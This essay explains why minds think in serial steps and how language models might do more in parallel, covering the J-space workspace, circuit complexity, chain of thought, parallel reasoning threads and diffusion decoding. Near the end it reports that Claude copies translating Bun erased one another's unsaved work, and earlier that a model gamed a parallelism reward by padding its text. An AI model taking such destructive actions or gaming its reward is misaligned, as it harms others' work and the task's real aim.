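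To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity, the researchers split the representation of an unspoken concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, even though that part was much smaller. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also kept the change from reaching the J-space.

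Some tasks hardly use the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but in the most severe version of the test it failed almost completely at problems with an unstated intermediate step. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write the steps down, as people do with pencil and paper.

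These experiments are good evidence that the model has a shared format that many of its processes can read, and that it uses this format more for flexible thinking than for routine work. In these respects, the format resembles the global workspace that Baars and Dehaene proposed for people. Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can try the method, but the main results so far come from Anthropic's own models.

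### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues used two measures of the J-space's capacity, one of which was the number of word directions active at once. To count them, they added directions until the next one improved the reconstruction of the vector no more than a random direction would. The count was typically about 25.

That count includes related words, so it doesn't measure the number of separate ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark", the J-space contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". For the second measurement, the researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which of them were among the 25 strongest words in the J-space at each comma.

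With a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any time, and the number did not grow as the list went on. That count covers all the relevant layers together, and a single layer contained only one or two of the words. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including those the model had not yet read. The model seems to have represented the category of animals instead of remembering each one. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

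Six unrelated words is close to the human limit, but the resemblance may mean little. The task only required the model to read the list, not to keep earlier words active, and the model could retrieve any of them later through attention. People trying to remember a list have to keep the words in mind because they have no other copy. Each position in the text also has its own J-space, so the model may hold more unspoken content across a passage than at any one point.

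The lens also cannot show bindings, because it treats the contents of the J-space as a loose collection of concepts, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. If the human limit is mainly a limit on bindings, as Oberauer argues, nobody has yet measured the equivalent limit in the J-space.

In one test, a language model told to think about two concepts at once could represent both, even at the same position. But it had difficulty solving an arithmetic problem with several steps while keeping another concept in mind. This suggests that demanding thoughts compete for some shared resource, but not that the model must handle them strictly one at a time.

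### What the workspace theorists say

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, an invited response by Dehaene and Naccache (2026). They helped develop the neuronal version of the workspace theory, so they have an interest in seeing it confirmed. They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark but describe several differences from the human workspace.

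Anthropic's early draft gave 25 as the only figure for the model's capacity. This seemed too high to Dehaene and Naccache, since most estimates for people are three or four. They suspected that many of the active words described different aspects of the same thing, and the experiments with lists that Anthropic added later supported this suspicion. Dehaene and Naccache still think it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of people.

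Gurnee and colleagues also tested for *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-none way in which information enters the human workspace. They fed the model a mixture of two words, such as the names of two countries. In the early layers, the model's activity reflected the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it moved sharply towards one country or the other. A serial bottleneck would require one thought to keep out an unrelated thought, and this result shows only competition between two readings of a single word.

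Finally, activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself by circulating, while information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. A person can keep thinking without saying or writing anything, but once a model has used all its layers, it has to write a token and read it back to continue. Dehaene and Naccache note that the layers may do some of what circulation does in the brain, so how much this difference matters depends on how many steps a problem needs.

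### A cost of generalising or a fault of training

Some of these results look like the limits that Frankland and colleagues predict for any mind that generalises. For example, models confuse objects that share features, and words that belong to the same category. Campbell and colleagues take binding errors as a sign that a model has reusable features, since a conjunctive code would avoid them.

If that explanation is right, better models should keep making the same kind of error. A model that became better at telling items apart without added resources should become worse at generalising, and training on particular combinations should do little to help with new ones. Accuracy should also still depend on how much the items have in common, even if it collapses at 60 objects instead of six.

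Models may instead fail because of how they were trained. Captions seldom mention the colour and position of every object, so an image encoder, the part of a model that turns pictures into vectors, may never have had to preserve those details. Ordinary text may also give a model little practice at tracking hundreds of changes to the same fact. If so, suitable training or a better encoder should remove most of the errors, even for combinations the model has never seen, without making the model generalise less well.

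The wide differences between models favour this second explanation for proactive interference. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better than both, which is hard to explain if models must give up much of their generality to resist interference. The errors also have little to do with combining features, because the task only requires finding the latest of several similar entries. For pictures, the evidence is more evenly balanced. Shared features clearly caused errors in 2024, but the location indices that Assouel and colleagues found offer a way to reduce those errors without giving up reusable features.

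Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same scene as a picture and as a written list of objects with their colours, shapes and positions. If errors from shared features disappeared with the list, the image encoder would be the likely cause. If they remained, the problem would lie deeper in the model, and researchers could then train it to bind features to objects and test it on new combinations. If the trained model handled 40 objects as well as four, without taking extra steps or generalising worse elsewhere, that would be strong evidence that a general mind doesn't have to have a small item limit. The model could still need many steps to solve a problem about those 40 objects.

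## Problems that must be solved in steps, and how fast the steps can go

Some problems seem to require any solver to take many steps in sequence, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The *serial depth* of a computation is the smallest number of steps that must be done one after another, however many processors are available. It is a property of the problem, unlike a serial bottleneck, which is a limit of the solver.

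### Shuffled cups and chains of pointers

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and someone reads out 1,024 shuffles, such as "swap the first and third cups". One way to find the ball is to follow the shuffles in order, but any two consecutive shuffles can also be combined into one. For example, swapping the first and third cups and then the first and second moves the first cup to third place, the second to first and the third to second.

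With enough helpers, this saves a lot of time. In the first round, 512 helpers each combine two neighbouring shuffles, which leaves 512. In the next round, 256 helpers combine those. After ten rounds only one shuffle is left, and it shows where the ball ends up. The helpers can combine them this way because the result doesn't depend on how they group the shuffles, as long as they keep them in order.

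A chain of pointers looks harder to shorten. Suppose someone has 1,000 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of another box. They start at box 1, go to the box named on its slip, and continue for 1,024 moves. Nobody can tell where the 500th move starts without knowing where the 499th ended.

Yet helpers can shorten this task too. Each box gets a helper, who looks up the slip in the next box and writes down where two moves lead. The helpers then use the new slips in the same way to find out where four moves lead, then eight, and after ten rounds they know where 1,024 moves lead. This takes 10,000 lookups instead of 1,024, because the helpers work out the answer for every box and not just for the boxes on the route.

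The method becomes useless when there are too many boxes. In 1999, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle in which the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number of more than 600 digits, and repeats this about 80 trillion times. Each possible remainder is like a box that points to another, but there are far more remainders than atoms in the universe. Rivest could skip most of the work because he knew the prime factors of the fixed number, but nobody knows how to skip it without them.

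### Problems with no known short cut

Computer scientists group problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, n. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NC contains the problems that many processors can solve much faster by working together. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines NC as the problems that can be solved in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The cups problem and the 1,000 boxes problem are both in NC.

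Without the limit on processors, almost nothing would need many steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a lookup table can give the answer for every input in very few sequential steps. But a table for 300-bit inputs would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁰.

Every problem in NC is also in P, because one computer can do all the helpers' work in turn. No one knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. The *P-complete* problems, which are the hardest in P to do in parallel, are the best candidates for problems outside NC. Any problem in P can be quickly translated into any one of them, so a fast parallel method for one would give a fast parallel method for everything in P.

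The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates, given its diagram and the values of its inputs. Each gate's output depends on the gates that feed it, and there seems to be no general way to skip ahead. Another P-complete problem, closer to everyday reasoning, is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules such as "if the window is open and it is raining, the floor gets wet", where the conclusion of one rule may be a condition of another.

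Most computer scientists believe that P-complete problems have no fast parallel solution, because decades of work have not produced one. But nobody has proved that NC and P are different. The claim that some practical problems need many serial steps therefore rests on a well-supported conjecture.

The conjecture concerns only the hardest cases of a problem as the input grows, so most cases that people meet could still be easy to solve in parallel. It also allows large speedups. If a problem takes a million steps on one processor, a method that takes a thousand rounds on many processors would not contradict the conjecture.

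### One pass through a transformer

A transformer processes every position in a text at once, but it has to go through its layers in order. A result computed at one position in the tenth layer can reach other positions only in the eleventh layer or later. A longer text therefore adds work that the model can do in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how many elementary operations Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, can do in a row in one pass. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, they found a limit of 11,662 at the longest text it accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the limit, because the model can use a tree to sum over the extra positions, as the helpers did with the shuffles.

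William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more general limit for transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Without a chain of thought, these transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if some gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought in this class.

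Tracking five shuffled cups is probably outside TC⁰. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this task is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the part of NC that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to log n. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which is another unproved conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through arbitrarily long lists of moves in one pass. A circuit of fixed depth can track four cups.

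A few limits can be proved without such a conjecture. Lijie Chen and two colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot apply that same number of functions in succession unless its vectors get much longer as the text grows. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) builds on limits of this kind and reports that writing out steps helps models on P-complete problems but not on problems in TC⁰.

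### What writing the steps down adds

When a model writes a token and reads it back, a result from its last layer returns to its first. A 1,000-token chain of thought therefore allows 1,000 passes, each of which can build on the ones before it. To track the cups, a model can write down their order after every shuffle.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from chains of different lengths:

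| Length of the chain for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| No chain | Solve only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more, and no known example of a problem where it helps |
| Proportional to n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, including one that tracks the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems in P |

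To show what a transformer can do with the longer chains, they assumed an idealised form of attention that divides all its weight equally among the positions it selects. They also assumed that a position cannot attend to itself, and they slightly changed how the model rescales its vectors between layers.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result with numbers of fixed precision, which is closer to how real models work. They proved that a chain of T tokens is enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates. In their construction, each token records the output of one gate, and attention retrieves the values that the next gate needs. However, they allow a different transformer for each input length and store the circuit's wiring in the codes for each position. Guhao Feng and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a chain lets transformers solve certain problems in arithmetic and dynamic programming,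 a method that builds a solution from the answers to smaller problems. Transformers of fixed depth probably can't solve these problems without a chain.

These theorems show that suitable settings of a model's parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to combine shuffles of five items. Without a chain, accuracy was usually about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. With a chain, even models with few layers did well. Some models were given the intermediate results as extra training targets but could not read them back while working. These models still did badly, so the chain's benefit did not come only from the extra information during training.

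The theorems mostly show what a long chain makes possible. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower limits on chain length are known. A model that writes 5,000 tokens before answering may therefore have needed far fewer.

### What happens when the chain is erased

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use their chains of thought by replacing the chains with filler just before the answer. It proves that a transformer can then do no better than a shallow circuit, however it was trained, because it has only a fixed number of passes left.

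Their main test used 60 of the 120 possible rearrangements of five items. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each rearrangement were always right on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased these running results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 answers.

He and colleagues also trained models to work without a chain, and measured how many rearrangements in a list they could track. Models with two layers managed about 8, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. The number of rearrangements grew much faster than the number of layers, so the models must have combined several per layer. A fixed number of layers still limits how many steps a model can follow, but that limit can be well above one step per layer.

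Some of the other results are better evidence about training than about depth. Models that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. The theory does not predict this failure, since a chain half as long still grows with the list, and models of the same size could follow about 30 rearrangements with no chain.

The researchers also gave a version of the task in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest was right 62% of the time with four rearrangements when it could write a chain, but no model exceeded 3% without one. Such a model should have more than enough layers to handle four rearrangements. The models did equally badly without a chain on two related tasks that a shallow circuit can solve. They apparently had not learned to do in one pass what their architecture allows.

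He and colleagues claim that one pass can do no better than guessing on long lists of this type. This claim must also depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, because an outright proof of the claim would settle the conjecture. The experiments are still good evidence that these models do real computation in their chains, and that the answer alone would not show this.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

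*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning, need more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation will not be enough. The paper calls a problem "inherently serial" only if it lies outside NC. Li and colleagues use the same phrase for problems that a fixed number of layers can't solve, so the five-cups problem is inherently serial by their definition but parallel by Liu's.

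Theory suggests that some problems must be solved in steps. In a system called Rule 110, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's new state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules describe the whole system, but predicting a cell many steps ahead is P-complete, so there is probably no general shortcut. Colliding balls can also imitate any computer, so predicting exactly where they will be is at least as hard.

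Liu and colleagues also cite experiments with trained systems. In a task where a simulated humanoid had to move around, an eight-layer network outperformed a four-layer network that was 16 times as wide. On four sets of mathematics problems, models did better when they used a given number of tokens for one long chain of reasoning than when they split them among several short chains and took a majority vote.

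The experimental evidence is mixed, however. *ParaThinker* (2025) reports that exploring several lines of reasoning can work better than extending a single one, while *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that parallel attempts need rapidly increasing compute on harder problems. Such results also depend on how well a model has learned to use long chains of reasoning, so they don't measure the serial depth of the problems.

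Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem may be inherently serial in general although most practical cases are not, and that an approximate answer may take far fewer steps than an exact one. A weather forecaster, for example, does not need the position of every molecule.

The first limitation is important for their argument about school mathematics. They argue that solving word problems is like evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations, and is therefore P-complete. But P-completeness applies to problems that can grow without limit. A school problem with ten operations has a serial depth of at most ten, which a model with dozens of layers might manage in one pass.

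Even a problem with great serial depth does not require a mind that does one thing at a time. Suppose a circuit has 100 layers of 1,000 gates. A solver that evaluates a whole layer at once needs 100 steps, while one that evaluates a single gate at a time needs 100,000. Serial depth could explain why any mind has to think in steps, but not why people do so little in each step or struggle to choose two unrelated responses at the same time.

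### Serial steps can be fast

Rivest designed his puzzle to take about 35 years, allowing for improvements in computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary computer for about three and a half years. Around the same time, another team finished in about two months using a chip configured for the purpose. Nobody had found a shortcut, so both computers performed all 80 trillion squarings in order. The faster one completed about 15 million a second.

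A brain's components are much slower than a computer's. In his 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency*, the AI writer Jacob Cannell notes that neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while computer chips run at about a billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 100 metres a second, and along wires at about half the speed of light. The computer is roughly a million times faster on both measures. Bostrom's estimate of ten million, mentioned earlier, assumes a lower firing rate and a faster chip.

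A neuron's firing and a chip's clock cycle do different amounts of work, so this ratio does not show how much faster a machine would think. Language models allow a more direct comparison. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters per token and one bit per character, produces

**100 × 4 × 1 = 400 bits per second**

This is 40 times the typist's ten bits per second. Specialised chips are faster still. In May 2025, Cerebras ran Llama 4 Maverick at about 2,500 tokens per second for a single user, or 10,000 bits per second by the same calculation.

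Like the typist's figure, this one doesn't measure how much thinking goes into each bit, and the model is composing a text instead of copying one. A model's phrasing may also be more predictable than ordinary English, and so carry less than one bit per character. A high rate also doesn't guarantee a quick answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering takes 100 seconds at 100 tokens a second, so a person who sees the solution immediately will finish first.

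A machine's speed advantage over a person is smaller when measured in reasoning steps than in component speed. A model running at 100 tokens a second writes five tokens in the 50 milliseconds of a human cognitive cycle. If it needs a 20-token sentence to record one step of reasoning, each step takes 200 milliseconds. That is no faster than a person making a simple decision, even though the chip's components are about a million times faster than neurons.

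Much of the delay comes from moving data. To produce each token, a model has to read the parameters it uses from memory. If it uses 100 billion parameters of one byte each, and the memory supplies ten trillion bytes a second, the reading alone takes 10 milliseconds. Companies can use each read to produce tokens for many users at once, but this raises throughput without making any one chain faster. Cerebras builds processors the size of a silicon wafer, which can keep far more data next to the circuits that use it.

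The serial depth of the model is a much smaller obstacle. If the largest Gemma 3 model needs at most 11,662 operations in a row, and each took a billionth of a second, one pass would take about 12 microseconds, allowing about 85,000 tokens a second. Actual speeds would be lower because real operations take longer and data has to travel, but the estimate shows that the number of steps is not what keeps current models near human speed.

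### Algorithms that a brain is too slow to run

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Cannell that if machines can take serial steps much faster than brains, they may be able to use methods that could never have evolved. For example, a method of recognising images might take far fewer operations in total but need 1,000 steps in a row. At 10 milliseconds per step, an animal using it would need ten seconds to recognise a predator, so the method would not have evolved, however little energy it took.

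Byrnes used the calculation of a sine to show how extra steps can save memory. A computer that must produce the answer in two clock cycles has to look it up in a giant table. With ten cycles, it can first reduce the angle to a standard range and use a smaller table. With 200 cycles, it can calculate the answer without any table. The brain has to recognise things within a few dozen steps, so it may use large amounts of memory in place of calculations it has no time for.

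Cannell replied that counting operations ignores the time and energy needed to move information. A serial computer with a large memory uses much of both to fetch data from far away, and the problem gets worse as the memory grows. A brain avoids this because its synapses both store and process information. Cannell estimates that an ideal parallel device measuring 10 cm by 10 cm could perform up to 10¹⁶ times as many operations as a purely serial one of the same size.

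Speed also takes energy. Cannell estimates that a computer built like a brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts if it ran 1,000 times faster and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. A brain-sized device using 10 megawatts would get hotter than the surface of the sun. He concludes that running slowly is probably a good use of the brain's energy, since a slow machine with a huge memory can learn more than a fast one with a small memory.

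These are strong reasons for evolution to have built a slow brain, but weaker reasons to expect machines to be slow. A machine does not have to fit inside a skull or run on 10 watts. If engineers spread it over ten metres to keep it cool, a signal travelling at half the speed of light would still cross it in about 70 nanoseconds. A neuron needs roughly 15,000 times as long to fire twice. Cannell expects an artificial brain to think faster on faster hardware, but he denies that some other design could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware.

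Cannell infers that the brain uses close to the smallest possible number of steps, because people can recognise objects and do other complicated tasks in about 100 milliseconds to a second. That leaves time for only a dozen to 100 steps between brain regions. His inference is plausible for vision, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, but less convincing for solving new problems, which can take people hours. He accepts that brains are probably inefficient at evolutionarily recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

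Byrnes suggested that a machine could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one. The parallel part would handle recognition and memory, and send the serial part the few calculations that benefit most from many quick steps. People already work this way when they use a calculator, but typing in each problem and reading the result takes far longer than the calculation. A machine with both parts built in could use the fast processor thousands of times within a single thought. Byrnes did not claim to know whether reasoning or planning contains many such calculations, and nobody has yet shown that either does.

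## What parallel hardware and parallel architectures can lift

Steven Byrnes has also suggested why a brain whose neurons work in parallel thinks about one thing at a time. He compares the cortex to a Hopfield network, the kind of memory that Frankland and colleagues used in their model. All the nodes of such a network work simultaneously, but they settle on a single stored pattern. Looking up 100 patterns requires querying the network 100 times in turn, or building 100 copies and querying each once.

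Byrnes counts whatever the cortex settles on as one thought, however much it contains. He can read a legal document while a song plays in his head, because the two use different parts of the cortex. He cannot imagine two songs at once or think about two unrelated legal documents at once, because both would need the same neurons. "One thought at a time" could be called true by definition, since any network is in only one state at a time. The more informative claim is that unrelated thoughts of the same kind compete for the same neurons, though Byrnes gives no exact rule for when that happens. Practice may allow some overlap, since musicians who lead changes of tune at Irish sessions have to recall the next tune while still playing the current one.

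### What copies gain and lose

Suppose a network takes 10 milliseconds to settle. It needs a second to answer 100 queries one at a time, while 100 copies can answer them in 10 milliseconds without interfering with each other.

But after copying, each copy learns what the others have read only if they send it. Suppose 100 copies of a legal expert each read one contract, and a clause in the 17th contract cancels the 60th. The copy reading the 17th has no reason to report the clause, and the copy reading the 60th never sees it. There are 4,950 pairs of contracts, and nobody knows beforehand which pairs matter. If every copy sent its whole contract to all the others, each would have to read all 100, and copying would save no time. Split-brain patients have a similar difficulty when they try to compare pictures shown to separate hemispheres.

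### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors help only with the part of a job that can be divided. If a share p of the work can be divided equally among N workers, the job gets faster by a factor of

**1 / [(1 − p) + p/N]**

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours and 90% of it can be divided. A thousand workers finish the divisible 90 hours in about five minutes, but the other 10 hours remain. The whole job takes 10.09 hours, so a thousand workers are only about 9.9 times faster than one. The table shows the gain for other cases.

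| Share that can be divided | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes collecting the results takes no time. If a coordinator needs six minutes to read each worker's report, the 100-hour job goes fastest with 30 workers, who finish it in 16 hours. With 1,000 workers, the coordinator spends 100 hours reading, so the job takes longer than it would take one person.

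Amdahl's law can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, in which the divisible part has grown. This increases throughput, but it doesn't help someone waiting for the answer to one hard question. Faster processors help that person more than additional ones do, because they also shorten the part that can't be divided.

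### Threads that split and rejoin

A language model that writes a single chain of thought is like one worker. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) describes a way for a model to divide the work itself:

1. The model reasons as usual until it reaches something it can divide. It then starts several child threads and writes a message to each.
2. The children are copies of the same model. They work simultaneously, and each sees only the message it received.
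3. Each child finishes by sending a message back.
4. The parent continues from its own earlier text and the returned messages, without seeing the children's working.

*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to reason in a similar way. The model outlines independent subtasks, works on them in separate threads, and then returns to a single chain. Training rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus when the longest path through the reasoning was short compared with the total text.

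On six sets of mathematics problems, this model got 71.9% right, compared with 72.2% for a version trained to reason in one chain. The text it had to write in sequence fell from an average of 15,100 tokens to 13,200, a speedup of 1.14 times. The speedup was only 1.03 times on a set of difficult competition problems from 2025, but 1.53 times on a set in which many problems contained separate calculations. The largest speedup on any one problem was 3.56 times.

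These figures count tokens, but the researchers also timed the model on 50 problems. It averaged 142 seconds with four processors and 162 seconds with one. By Amdahl's law, one would expect this gain if the four processors could share only about 17% of the work. Lian and colleagues also cite the law, and add that threads of unequal length and the work of coordinating them reduce the gain.

The small gain does not show that the rest of the reasoning had to be serial. The model first learned parallel reasoning from ordinary chains that another model had divided afterwards, so it may have missed better ways to split a problem. The bonus was also an imperfect incentive, because a model can earn more of it by writing extra text in parallel. When one version of the training gave the bonus too much weight, the model wrote 43% more text in total and its accuracy on one set of problems fell from 79.9%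 to 74.8%.

Threads can also each attempt the whole problem instead of dividing it into parts. *Parason* (2026) reports that rewarding separate attempts improved accuracy, while rewarding division into subtasks reduced latency. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one right answer, though the model still has to recognise which answer is right.

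### Filling in many words at once

A diffusion language model applies parallelism to a smaller unit of work, the words within a single text. It starts with a stretch of blanks, predicts a word for every blank at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats this for the remaining blanks. If it keeps eight words per round, it can write 1,000 words in 125 rounds. In May 2025 Google reported that Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model of this kind, generated 1,479 tokens per second.

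The words that a model fills in together may not fit together. In the usual method, the model works out the probabilities for each blank separately, and then treats the probability of a combination as the product:

**q(y₁, y₂, …, yₘ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(yₘ)**

This is correct only if the words do not depend on each other once the surrounding text is known. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example with two blanks, where the prompt allows only "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". If both answers are equally likely, the first word should be "Harry" half the time and the second should be "Wars" half the time. A model that chooses the two words independently will write "Harry Wars" a quarter of the time and "Star Potter" another quarter. An ordinary language model avoids this because it has already written the first word when it chooses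 the second.

More accurate predictions would not remove the error, because the probabilities for each blank were already right. *ParallelBench* (2025) concludes that dependence between words limits parallel writing even for an ideally designed model.

The number of rounds a text needs depends on how its words constrain each other, not on its length. Suppose a model has to write a random row of 30 heads and tails with an even number of heads. If it fills in all 30 at once, it will be right only half the time. But two rounds are enough if it fills in 29 at once and then chooses the last to make the number of heads even. A proof in which each line depends on the one before may need as many rounds as it has lines.

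Existing diffusion models still face this trade-off. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that masked diffusion models still perform worse than models that write one word at a time. One such diffusion model, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, is most precise when it fills in a single token per round, which gives up the advantage of generating tokens in parallel. Part of the reason may be the models' training text. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) measured how strongly words depend on what precedes them and found that in written mathematical reasoning, this dependence grows as the reasoning goes on. A model trained on such text may learn to work from left to right even when it could work in another order.

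Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has the model predict which blanks depend on each other, so that it can fill in those that depend least on each other at the same time. The work on soft tokens feeds a blend of the likely words for each blank back into the model before it chooses one. If "Harry" is likely in the first blank, "Potter" can then become more likely in the second. This reduces the errors, but the model has to take another step before the words can influence one another.

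### Thoughts that hold several paths

When a model writes a word in its chain of thought, it discards the other words it might have written. It can keep these possibilities open if it feeds its output vector straight back in as the next input instead of converting it to a word. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) calls such a vector a continuous thought. A single continuous thought can combine several possibilities by adding together the vectors that represent them.

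*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) shows how this can help with a search. The model receives a map of one-way streets, a starting junction and two possible destinations, and must work out which destination it can reach. Its first continuous thought combines all the junctions one street from the start. Each later thought adds the junctions one street further on, so the search follows all routes at once. A model that reasons in words has to name one junction at a time and may follow a route to a dead end.

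The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem in D continuous thoughts, where D is the diameter of the map, roughly the largest number of streets on the shortest route between any two junctions. For written chains, the best known result for fixed-depth transformers requires a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the number of junctions. On a map with 1,000 junctions and a diameter of ten, that is ten continuous thoughts compared with on the order of a million written steps.

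The comparison overstates the advantage, because nobody has proved that written chains need that many steps. Someone with a pencil could mark each junction on reaching it and avoid exploring from it twice. Many processors working in parallel can also solve route-finding in few rounds, so the result doesn't reduce the serial depth of any problem that seemed to need many steps.

The design suits this problem particularly well because every route needs the same operation, following all the streets out of a junction. The vector also has to record only which junctions the search has reached, not which route led to each, so there is little to bind. But a vector of 1,000 numbers has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, enough for 1,000 junctions to have one each. With more junctions, the codes have to overlap and can interfere.

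In the paper's experiments, models learned to combine routes in this way without being explicitly trained to do so. This shows that models can learn the method in practice, but the evidence applies only to work on many versions of one question. A model thinking about two unrelated contracts would need a different operation for each.

### Which limit each design lifts

The three designs relieve different limits, and none of them relieves all three.

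| Design | Number of items | One thread at a time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads that split and rejoin | More in total, but no thread sees everything | Lifted for parts that are independent | About an eighth less text in sequence, on average, in *ThreadWeaver* |
| Diffusion language models | No clear change | Many words at once, usually within one piece of text | Much lower when the words depend little on each other |
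| Continuous thoughts | Many possibilities in one thought, if the same operation suits them all | Several paths at once, but one thought still follows another | Far fewer steps for some searches |

A machine could use all three together, for example by running 100 threads that each fill in many words at once. The gain would still depend on how much of the problem the threads could solve independently.

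### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some large jobs can be split almost entirely into parts that can be done in parallel. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, supervised by Sumner alone. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, but nobody tested this. Sumner is also not a neutral source, because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

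Sumner used about 50 workflows over the 11 days. In each, one copy of Claude did a piece of work, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Up to four workflows ran at once, each with 16 copies, so about 64 copies were working at the busiest times.

According to Anthropic's guide to such projects, they divide well because different copies can translate different files without waiting for one another, the old code specifies what the new code should do, and a test suite automatically tests the result. Bun's tests made more than a million checks on some systems, and every failed test became a task for one of the copies.

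Most of the copies were therefore doing algorithmic work. The difficult general decisions came first and were mostly serial. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and they recorded the answers in a guide that all the copies followed. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to the rest.

Even so, within about two minutes of starting on the full set of files, some of the copies were running commands that set aside or erased the others' unsaved work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies among four separate working folders.

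At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, they could have matched the original code's line count in seven hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and none of the code worked at that point. The copies then had to fix about 16,000 errors reported by the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and then the test failures. If writing took two of the 11 days, the project would still have taken nine days even if the writing had been instant.

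Testing also brought back a serial step. Rebuilding a large program is slow, so Anthropic's guide recommends letting only one process do it. The copies send their corrections to that process, which combines them, rebuilds the program once and tests the result.

Projects with less settled designs need more of this waiting. Mike Krieger, also at Anthropic, moved another program from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend while restructuring it. He ran the whole translation three times, revised the rules after each result, and kept only the third version. He could not learn from a complete run until it had finished, however many copies he used.

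Sumner reports that the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One of them shows how divided work can go wrong. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and a copy had set the size of one part of it to a temporary value, with a note that a later stage would supply the right one. No later stage did, so the limit dropped from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

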